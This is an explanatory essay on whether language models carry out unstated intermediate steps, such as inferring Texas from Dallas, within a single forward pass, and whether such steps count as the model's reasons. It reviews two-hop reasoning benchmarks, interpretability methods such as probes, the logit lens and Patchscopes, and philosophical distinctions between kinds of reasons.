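# Do Language Models Use Intermediate Considerations Within a Forward Pass, and Are These Their Reasons?

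## How a language model computes an answer, and what counts as acting for a reason

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, takes in text and predicts how it continues. Many questions require an intermediate step that the question doesn't state, and a model will often give the right answer in one word without writing that step down. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have often found the unwritten step inside the model, and changing it there often changes the answer.

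It is less clear whether a model's intermediate step counts as its reason for an answer or only helps cause the answer. When a person makes a choice, some of what happened beforehand counts as the person's reason, while other events, such as the firing of a particular nerve, only helped cause the choice. Deciding which description fits the model's step requires some knowledge of how the network computes and some philosophy of action, the branch of philosophy that studies what it is to act and to act for a reason.

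Two examples will serve throughout. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the company Anthropic, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". On the face of it this takes two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The word "Texas" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. If the network represents Texas on the way, Texas is an intermediate concept, a concept inside the network that is neither given in the input nor the output itself. But the network may not need it. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, the model could have met a similar sentence in training and memorised the ending, which would be a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. (Their measurements found both routes at work.)

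In the practical example, someone asks a model to choose dish A or dish B for a dinner guest with a peanut allergy and to reply with only the letter. Dish A is chicken satay. To choose well, the model must infer that satay contains peanuts, because the request does not include this fact.

### From a text to the next token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. For each token, the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers that may have several thousand entries. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Researchers call the running vector at a token's position the residual stream. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

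Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for any given token, it draws on the vectors at that position and at all earlier ones. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Leaving out some housekeeping operations, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) has the whole update in one line:

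new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The residual stream is also the only channel through which information moves across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Any information about Texas that passes from an early layer to a later one must therefore go through these vectors, which researchers can read and change.

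After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the last position by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function turns these scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one run of the network, from input text to a prediction of the next token. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and starts another forward pass on the longer text.

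A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out as text before its answer, using one forward pass for each token. Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons "in its head", meaning that the steps occur during the forward pass and are not written out.

### Several steps before one token

One forward pass could perform several steps of inference, because the layers run in series and each can use what the layers below it have computed. For example, before the model produces a token, a low layer could add information about Texas at the position of the word "Dallas". Attention in a higher layer could then carry that information to the end of the sentence, where a still higher layer could combine it with "capital" and add information that favours "Austin".

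Attention in layer 40 reads the vectors at earlier positions as they stood after layer 39, so information moves to later layers or later positions in the text, but never back to an earlier layer. If the model first represented Texas in the top layer, no layer would remain to look up its capital.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this limit precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. In a standard transformer, results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only if the model writes a token, which then enters the next pass at the bottom. A forward pass can therefore do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. The researchers measured the limit by finding the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the chain is at most 4,490 operations long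 in the one-billion-parameter version and 11,662 in the 27-billion-parameter version. These are operations like adding two numbers, so the figures are a poor guide to how many inferences would fit into a pass.

A similar measure comes from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, who give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

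Here L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors and S the number of tokens in the text, with each logarithm rounded up. For a model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the text adds only 60, about one per cent. How much a model can do in sequence without writing anything down therefore depends mostly on its number of layers.

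That budget has grown slowly. Among open-source models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Some newer designs could increase depth considerably by running the same layers several times in a loop or by feeding the final vector back in as input without turning it into a token. OpenAI has not published the full design of GPT-6 Astra, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the model's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This matters little for the Dallas question, which in principle needs only a few layers in the right order.

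### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual working explanation of how a list of numbers could stand for Texas. According to this hypothesis, a network represents features of its input as directions in the space of its activations, which are the numbers it computes on a particular input. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the current form of the hypothesis to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

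If a model's vectors had only three entries, the direction for Texas might be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the vector at some position (2, 1, 5). Multiplying the entries pairwise and adding the results gives how far the vector extends along the Texas direction: 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. The higher this number, the more strongly the vector represents Texas. No single entry stands for Texas, and the 5 in the third place can carry something unrelated. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a vector in a real model extends along thousands of directions at once. For an entity such as Texas, the length along its direction is roughly how salient the input makes that entity for predicting the next token. Because Texas and California each have their own direction, a researcher could replace one with the other in a vector and leave most of the rest unchanged.

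The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation, since there is good evidence that networks represent some things in other ways. Researchers may not need to look past individual neurons to find concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that a computation can be accounted for with as few neurons from the model's feed-forward layers as directions extracted by a separate learning method. The experiments on intermediate concepts do not require the full hypothesis, only that some identifiable pattern in the activations corresponds to Texas and that researchers can alter it.

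### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers use "reason" in several senses. A consideration is a fact, or apparent fact, that could count for or against a belief or an action. A justifying (or "normative") reason is a consideration that actually favours an action. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on. An explanatory reason is whatever explains why the action happened, even if the agent never considered it.

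Often the same fact justifies, motivates and explains an action, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses the example of Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she has been unfaithful. She has not, so nothing even seems to justify the killing, and infidelity would not justify it anyway. Her supposed infidelity motivates Othello, but the fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing. He does not reason from that fact, because he is thinking about what Desdemona has done and not about his own beliefs. His jealousy also helps to explain the killing, but he does not weigh it as a consideration.

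The same distinctions apply to the dinner example. The fact that satay contains peanuts is a justifying reason to choose dish B, whether or not any model represents it. The network's large activation along a peanut direction may explain why it output B. The question about motivating reasons is whether the model chose B in light of the fact that satay contains peanuts, and neither point settles it. A model could also go wrong as Othello did. If the network wrongly represented dish B as the one with peanuts and output A, the candidate for its motivating reason would be false.

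In both cases, the candidate reason would be what the vector represents, not the vector itself. Most philosophers now hold that people act on what they believe, which is a fact or supposed fact about the world, and not on the mental state of believing it. If a model has a reason for choosing B, the reason is that satay contains peanuts, and the activations are at most how the model represents that fact. The Dallas question is about a reason for belief, because the fact that Dallas is in Texas supports the conclusion that the answer is Austin. The philosophical literature on motivating reasons deals mainly with action, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an account of what it is for a fact to favour something should arguably cover beliefs as well.

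### Reasons without deliberation

It can make sense to ask for a model's reasons even when it replies with one letter and has not deliberated in writing, because people often act for reasons without deliberating. A driver brakes because a child has stepped into the road, with no train of thought in between, and the driver's reason is still clear. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* allows for such cases by describing a motivating reason as a premise in the practical reasoning, "if any", that leads to the action.

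There is also an argument that some responses to reasons must come without deliberation. People deliberate for reasons. For example, a traveller starts to think about other routes because the train is not running. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, that deliberation would require an earlier one, and so on without end.

Not everyone counts quick actions as done for reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes people who see the last bus about to leave and start running. They may be running to reach the bus in time, or so that the driver sees them and waits, and they may have no idea which. Butterfill grants that the running has a purpose and that there are good reasons for it, but keeps the phrase "done for reasons" for actions that people do partly because they are aware of their reasons as reasons. A model might well fail to meet this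 stricter standard. However, the reasons need not be foremost in the agent's mind, as long as the agent could give them if needed. Answering at once, without written reasoning, therefore does not rule a model out, and it is still fair to ask whether such a model answers for reasons.

### Four claims

Someone who says a model "used" Texas, or "took the peanuts into account", could mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

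1. The decoding claim: researchers can read the concept off the network's activations.
2. The causal claim: the activations that carry the concept affect the output.
3. The content claim: they affect the output in virtue of what they represent.
4. The reason claim: the model acts on the consideration as its reason.

None of the first three entails the next without further argument.

A network can hold information that it does not use, so decoding a piece of information from its activations does not show that the information caused the answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a network correctly retrieved the middle item of a two-step question, but its higher layers often did not use it. In such a case, a researcher could read "Texas" from the activations even though the answer depended on something else.

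The step from the causal claim to the content claim is easier to overlook. A heavy dictionary dropped on a keyboard makes letters appear on the screen, but the words printed in it have no effect on which letters appear. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, here a direction in the activations, and the content is what it represents, here the state of Texas. Altering the vehicle can change an answer for reasons unrelated to its content. For instance, the altered vector may be so unlike anything from training that the later layers produce nonsense. The content claim gains support when the change in the answer matches the change in content, as when replacing Texas with California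 yields "Sacramento" rather than an arbitrary wrong word.

A state can affect behavior because of what it represents without supplying anyone's reason for acting. The human visual system estimates how far away a cup is partly from small differences between the images in the two eyes. The states that register those differences guide the hand well because of what they represent. But people don't reach further forward for the reason that their two retinal images differ by some fraction of a degree, and most have never heard of the difference. Each of those states is a mere causal step, which means that it helps cause what the person does but isn't something the person acts on as a reason. The content claim is true whether the peanut representation is a mere causal step toward the letter B, like those visual states, or supplies a reason for answering B, as the child in the road supplies the driver's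 reason for braking.

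## Two-step questions answered without written reasoning

A two-hop question requires combining two facts, as in "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The unstated middle item, here Texas, is called the bridge entity. The simplest way to test whether a model can take an unstated step is to ask it a two-hop question and have it reply immediately with only the answer, so that any combining has to happen before it writes a word.

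In 2023 Ofir Press and colleagues reported that models often knew both facts and still got the combined question wrong. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions that a model fails even though it can answer both of the single-fact questions. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, later studies found that the failures varied a good deal with the subject and the setting. Models have since improved, so the 2023 figures are out of date. Many of the questions also had a flaw that makes even the correct answers hard to interpret.

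### Shortcuts and guesses

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without working through both hops. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Answering in two steps means first finding the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But Johansson's name and "United States" appear together in many documents, so the model might produce the answer from her name alone. It could also ignore the name and guess "United States" because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

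Yang and colleagues found that for 85% of the questions in Press and colleagues' test set, the person and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public training corpus. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%. One shared document doesn't prove that a model took the shortcut, but it means that a right answer is weak evidence of two-step inference. If some of the right answers came from shortcuts, models were worse at combining facts than the original gap suggested.

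Yang and colleagues built a new test set, SOCRATES, to block both routes. They started with about 100,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers instead searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public corpora. They dropped every question whose first and last items appeared in the same document under any of their names. They would have dropped the Dallas question, since many documents mention both Dallas and Austin.

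To catch guesses, they asked each question again with the specific information removed, for instance with "the person" in place of Johansson's name. If a model still gave the right answer, they excluded the question for that model. They also excluded replies that included the middle item before the answer. Each model's score covered only those of the 7,232 questions in the final set whose two facts it could supply correctly when tested on each separately.

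Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the best of the 41 models tested, correctly answered 82.6% and 84.5% of the questions whose bridge entity was a country, but only 6.7% and 5.7% of those whose bridge entity was a year. Their overall scores of 8.4% and 7.6% are misleading because 6,975 of the questions go through a year and only 166 through a country. The country scores rest on those 166 questions, although high scores on some question types held up when the researchers extended the search for shared documents to the whole web. With a written chain of thought, GPT-4o's overall score rose to 92.8%.

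Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training texts more often present facts about them together, or already combined. If so, it is less clear how much of the combining the model does itself. Their cleanest case is a small test of OLMo 7B, whose developers published all its training data in order, so no stand-in for that data was needed. There were 110 questions for which the model had learned both facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It got 13 of these right at some stage of training, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the separate facts first. The first and last items had never appeared in the same training sequence.

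### Invented facts

A more reliable way to rule out memorised answers is to make up the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing". They then fine-tuned models on these facts, which means they trained existing models further on a small set of new texts. The two facts in a chain always appeared in separate documents, and each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

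For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?) with its answer, so that the model could learn to combine facts of this type. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

All four models, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, learned the individual facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure answer probabilities for two of the models, and both assigned the correct city no higher probability than a city picked at random from the other test answers.

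The failure does not seem to be explained by facts being stored in the wrong layers. For the second lookup to use the first, the marriage has to be available in a lower layer than the birthplace. If facts landed in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in a workable order and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed. They also trained the model directly to represent the bridge entity at the right point in the question, but it learned to do so only for the training questions, not for new ones.

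The result changed when only one of the facts was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of fictional people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's is Scala. They then asked about real properties of each person's favourite language, such as who created it, which the model had already learned in its original training. Across 17 sets of invented facts, on subjects from programming languages to countries of birth, the model answered correctly without written reasoning about 20% of the time on average, clearly above chance.

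The model can't have recalled a direct link between the name and Martin Odersky, Scala's creator. The name is made up, so no document from the original training could have contained that link, and the fine-tuning texts mentioned only Scala. The model also couldn't beat chance by guessing from the rest of the question, because different people have different favourite languages. A Finnish surname might suggest someone's country of birth, but not that they prefer Scala. To name Odersky more often than chance, the model must use both the new fact from fine-tuning and the older fact that Odersky created Scala.

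Still, 20% is low. The model could recall over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored around 65% if it had always combined them correctly. When it could recall both facts, it combined them less than a third of the time.

Balesni and colleagues also found that models answered some questions correctly when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence, because a model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing from a document that mentions both.

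### Why the middle item matters

It is not clear why one real fact makes such a difference. Balesni and colleagues suggest the trouble is that the bridge entity has two roles. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To look up Hay's birthplace, it needs Hay as an input, and an internal state suited to producing the word may not work for looking up facts. A written chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes "Hay", which then becomes an input.

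Zhang and Chen (2026) found some support for this idea in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They trained small networks on artificial facts and tested them on questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer and a looped one, which runs its layers more than once, both answered almost none of the questions. Zhang and Chen then designed looped networks that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as an ordinary input token. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the final answer. When they were trained to predict every token, as real language models are, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the networks could still recall both facts.

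Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some of these people also appeared in texts that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. Later question-and-answer training left out some of the people in these combined texts. With the best mix of texts, a model answered 76% of two-hop questions about them correctly. For people who had appeared only in plain biographies, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% whatever the mix. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Their largest model had only 774 million parameters, so this may not hold for today's models.

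In each of these failures, the middle item, like the first, was new to two-step questions. Hay was as unfamiliar as Russ, and the friends of people in Karmim's second group all belonged to that group too. In the success with real facts, the first item was new, but the model had met the middle one, Scala, in many contexts. The middle item's familiarity may explain the different results, though the experiments also differ in other ways. If so, Texas is about as favourable a middle item as one could choose.

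### Real facts that nobody puts together

A dataset from January 2026 combines real facts that few writers would connect. A typical question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The answer is radon, element 86, because Tesla died at 86. Other questions ask for the Nobel laureate of a year computed from an atomic number, or for the motto of the 35th state to join the Union.

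The design includes several controls:

- Each question type has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.
- The questions avoid descriptions so familiar that they work like a name. "The 17th US president" is practically another way of writing "Andrew Johnson", so it would hardly count as a step.
- The facts are ones that strong models know. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.
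- The reply must consist of the answer alone.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Guessing would score 5%, so on three-hop questions GPT-4 did no better than guessing and Opus 4 did only a little better. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

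For Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4, these scores come from prompts in which the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't state the middle step. It gives the network more positions to compute at but adds hardly any depth.

There are two reasons for caution. First, unlike Yang and colleagues, the dataset's creator did not search training texts for the answers, so the argument against memorisation depends on how unlikely the pairings are. Second, users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so the test had to start the model's reply for it and mark any response that included reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning could have gone undetected, but the near-chance scores on four-hop questions are evidence against this, because a model using hidden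 written reasoning should have got many of them right.

In a related test, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0% when asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. Their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0% when the question asked for the element whose atomic number was such a sum. A network can look up two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. The drop fits the limit on how much a forward pass can do in sequence.

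### Facts in the prompt and facts from memory

Accuracy also depends on whether the model is given the facts or has to recall them. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested openly available models with reasoning switched off, on chains of Wikidata facts such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, the three models in the main comparison (from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families) answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. When the same models had to recall the facts from memory, they answered only 37 to 64% of two-hop questions correctly, and no more than 12% of those with four or more hops, even though they knew each separate fact.

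The memory scores may be somewhat too high. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked items that were not neighbours, but they didn't search training texts, and many documents could mention both *Jaws* and Steven Spielberg's year of birth.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that models probably do better with facts in the prompt because attention can read both facts directly, so the network doesn't have to retrieve either from its feed-forward layers. The dinner request combines the two cases, since the guest's allergy is in the prompt but the model has to recall that satay contains peanuts.

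Models don't automatically acquire the ability to answer two-step questions without written reasoning, even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models of up to eight billion parameters, trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt listed three people's birth years, then matched each of them with another person born in the same year. The model had to give the birth year of one of the people in the second group. Guessing would score 33.3%, and the best models reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text came first.

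### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

The newest models can handle more steps. In September 2026 Subramani wrote 24 new questions and put each one at least 20 times to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any of the replies. Four of the questions are versions of the same problem, each longer than the last. In the shortest, the model must count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. The longer versions replace "Belgrade" with a description from which the model must work out the city.

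| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

All four versions have the same answer, so a model that was guessing a likely element should do equally well on each. Astra's scores fall as the chain grows, which suggests that the added steps make a difference, though longer questions may also be harder to parse. Astra may also have skipped steps, since the words "Danube", "airport" and "inventor" might be enough for it to identify the right person without working out which capital lies farthest downstream. Subramani accepts that this may have happened in some questions but thinks it unlikely for most, and puts Astra's limit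 at roughly four or five hops, against two or three for Sol. The test is small and informal, but the gap between the two models is too large to be noise.

Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once, and Subramani suspects that this is what helps. A middle item that first appeared in a high layer could then go back through the lower layers, which can't happen in an ordinary transformer. The model still does this before it produces a token. Raschka points out that reused layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have a similar effect.

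### What the answers leave open

Tests of this kind can show that a model combined two facts, but not which internal state carried the middle step or whether any single state did. Several different processes could produce the same output. When Llama 3 8B names Odersky, it may have represented Scala and then looked up its creator. Or it may have represented several candidate languages at once, with Scala only slightly ahead. Fine-tuning may also have tied some of Scala's associations, including Odersky, directly to Nadia's name. In that case the facts were combined during training, and the forward pass could reach the answer without representing Scala.

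Wrong answers are just as ambiguous, because the network may never have found the middle item, or may have found it and failed to use it. So behaviour alone doesn't establish even the decoding claim, the weakest of the four, but a high score on a well-controlled test is a good reason to look for the middle item inside the network.

The dinner example is harder still. A model choosing at random between dish B and the satay would be right half the time. Repeating the test with many dishes would rule out luck. But recipes and menus often mention satay alongside allergy warnings, so a model could learn to steer allergic guests away from it without representing, when it chooses, that satay contains peanuts.

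## Reading intermediate concepts from a model's internal states

If a model uses Texas as an intermediate step in answering the Dallas question, something in its activations should correspond to Texas before it writes "Austin". The two main ways to look for it are to train a small classifier to recognise the concept and to translate the activations into words using the model's own output step.

### Training a probe

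A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for US states, a researcher could run a model on thousands of sentences that each mention a city, save the vector at the city's position after layer 15, say, and label each vector with the city's state. The model itself stays fixed, and only the probe learns. A linear probe has the form

probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

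Here h is the saved vector, A is a matrix with one row for each U.S. state, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the scores, Ah + b, into probabilities. Each row of A is a direction, so the score for Texas depends on how far h extends along the Texas direction. Training adjusts A and b until the correct states get high probabilities.

The researcher then tests the probe on new vectors. If Dallas was among the training cities, the probe could have learned to label vectors typical of Dallas "Texas", and it would then give the right state even if the network represented only the city. Testing on cities left out of training makes it much harder for the probe to succeed this way.

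### The logit lens

A probe needs labelled examples, and it can find only the property that the researcher chose in advance. The logit lens has neither limitation. According to a course chapter by Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, it first appeared in an anonymous blog post. It applies the model's output step to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there:

probabilities = softmax(LayerNorm(x) W)

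Here, x is the vector after the chosen layer, LayerNorm is a rescaling the model normally applies just before its last step, and W is the matrix that scores the vocabulary, with one column per token.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that vectors have two entries and the vocabulary has three words, and ignore the rescaling. The columns of W are (2, 0) for "Texas", (0, 2) for "Austin" and (1, −2) for "piano". At the last word of the Dallas sentence, the vector is (2, 1) after a middle layer and (1, 2) after a late one. Multiplying entries pairwise and adding gives these scores and probabilities:

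| Layer | Texas | Austin | piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 4 (86.7%) | 2 (11.7%) | 0 (1.6%) |
| Late | 2 (11.9%) | 4 (88.0%) | −3 (0.1%) |

The top word changes from "Texas" to "Austin", as one would expect if the network found the state first and then its capital.

The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent words in roughly the same format as the last layer, which isn't always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that its results are hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because the format can drift between layers. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate translation for each layer, and the more recent Jacobian lens also adjusts for the layers in between. When a name has several tokens, researchers usually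 look only for the first. Failing to find "Texas" with a lens is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

### Searching for the bridge entity

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic search for bridge entities in ordinary pretrained models. The researchers, several of whom later built the SOCRATES test, generated 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for example, the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They ran the prompts through Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

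For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then repeated the measurement after changing the song to "Thriller", or "the singer" to "a plagiarist", so that the phrase no longer described Wonder. If the network identifies the singer, the log probability should be higher for the original phrase. By chance, this would happen half the time.

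At the best layer, the original phrase scored higher than the version with a changed song in 71% of cases for the smallest model, 72% for the middle one and 78% for the largest. It scored higher than the version with a changed relation in 63%, 64% and 76% of cases. This is substantial evidence for the first hop, and it gets stronger with model size.

The result for the smallest model is weaker because the 71% came from layer 31, the last layer (numbering starts at zero). At that layer, the score is the probability that the model would write "Stevie" next, and the model has no layers left in which to look up his mother. Writers often name a person straight after describing them, so a model could predict the name without using it for anything else. The changed-relation test peaked earlier, at layer 20.

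To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged the vector in the direction that most increased the score for "Stevie" and checked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases for the three model sizes, against 50% by chance. Unlike performance on the first hop, performance on the second did not improve with model size.

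Both tests succeeded together in up to 46% of cases for the smallest model, compared with 25% expected by chance. This figure is an average, and results differed widely between types of question. For example, when the prompt asked for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the second-hop test succeeded in 82 to 89% of cases.

The weaker evidence for the second hop is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues changed one layer at a time and followed one possible route, so they may have underestimated how often the models combined facts. But they counted any shift of the predictions in the right direction as a success, however small, so even a high percentage wouldn't show that the answer depended much on Stevie Wonder. The flat trend comes from models released in 2023, and newer models answer many more two-hop questions correctly.

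### When the answer appears before the middle step

If the network works through the hops in order, Texas should become readable in a lower layer than Austin. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions with two, three and four hops. The main analysis included only questions that the model answered correctly and for which it could also supply each separate fact. The models were GPT-J, with six billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B.

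They used Patchscopes, rather than a lens, to have the model itself describe one of its activations. They took a vector from the run on the question and inserted it at a placeholder in another prompt, after short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. The model then continued the pattern by describing whatever the placeholder seemed to stand for. If the description named Texas, they counted Texas as readable from that vector. They took vectors from the end of the name that the question starts from, such as "Dallas", and from the last token of the question.

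The table gives the results for Llama 3. The first two columns of numbers show the average earliest layer at which each item became readable.

| Question | First middle item, at the starting name | Answer, at the end of the question | Questions where the answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| Three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| Four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

The last column covers only questions where both items were readable at some layer. At the end of four-hop questions, the items appeared in reverse order, with the answer at layer 4.2 on average, the third middle item at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4.

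The averages are less reliable than they seem. In GPT-J, the answer did not appear before the first middle item on average at any length; for four hops, the answer appeared at layer 9.5 and the first middle item at layer 5.4. Descriptions produced from low layers are also noisy and may name a common country or city by chance, and a single chance match can make an item seem to appear early. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the descriptions least related to the question. The four-hop reversal in Llama 3 remained, but under one filter the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

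They also tested whether the low-layer activations at the end of the question affected the answer. They ran each question normally, then again with random noise added to the starting name's vectors. Finally, they repeated the normal run but replaced a single activation with its counterpart from the noisy run, and measured

effect = P(correct answer in the normal run) − P(correct answer after the replacement)

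A large drop means the answer depended on that activation. In GPT-J, replacing low-layer activations at the last few tokens caused a larger drop than replacing those at the starting name, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacements at the last tokens caused a much smaller drop than those at the starting name. High-layer attention at the last token also mattered, and it mattered more for longer chains.

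Liu and colleagues conclude that low layers recall many associated items at once, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in higher layers selects what is relevant to the question. On this account, the network doesn't resolve one hop after another in a fixed sequence, and an early answer can influence the result without replacing the slower route.

The readouts and the interventions don't match well, though. The reversal is clearest in Llama 3, where the early activations at the end of the question mattered little. They mattered more in GPT-J, where the average order was not reversed. Each replacement also changed everything the activation carried, not just any trace of the answer. So the hunch is a plausible explanation, but the experiments don't yet establish it.

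The study is more convincing as a warning against inferring the steps of a computation from the order in which concepts appear. On average, the two-hop results still fit the expected order, with the intermediate concept (Texas) before the answer (Austin), but more than a third of individual questions showed the reverse. Even when Texas appears first, the network may have reached Austin without using it, and when Austin appears first, the readout may have missed an earlier representation of Texas.

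### What a probe can read that the network doesn't use

Any vector that identifies Dallas contains enough information for a probe to work out "Texas", if the probe supplies the geography. The probe could learn that geography during its own training, and the step from Dallas to Texas would then take place in the probe and not in the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the more general point that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in the input.

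Their remedy is the control task. In one experiment, they trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Since nothing about the language explains these labels, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word goes with which label. The difference between the two accuracies measures how far the probe's success goes beyond memorising:

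selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

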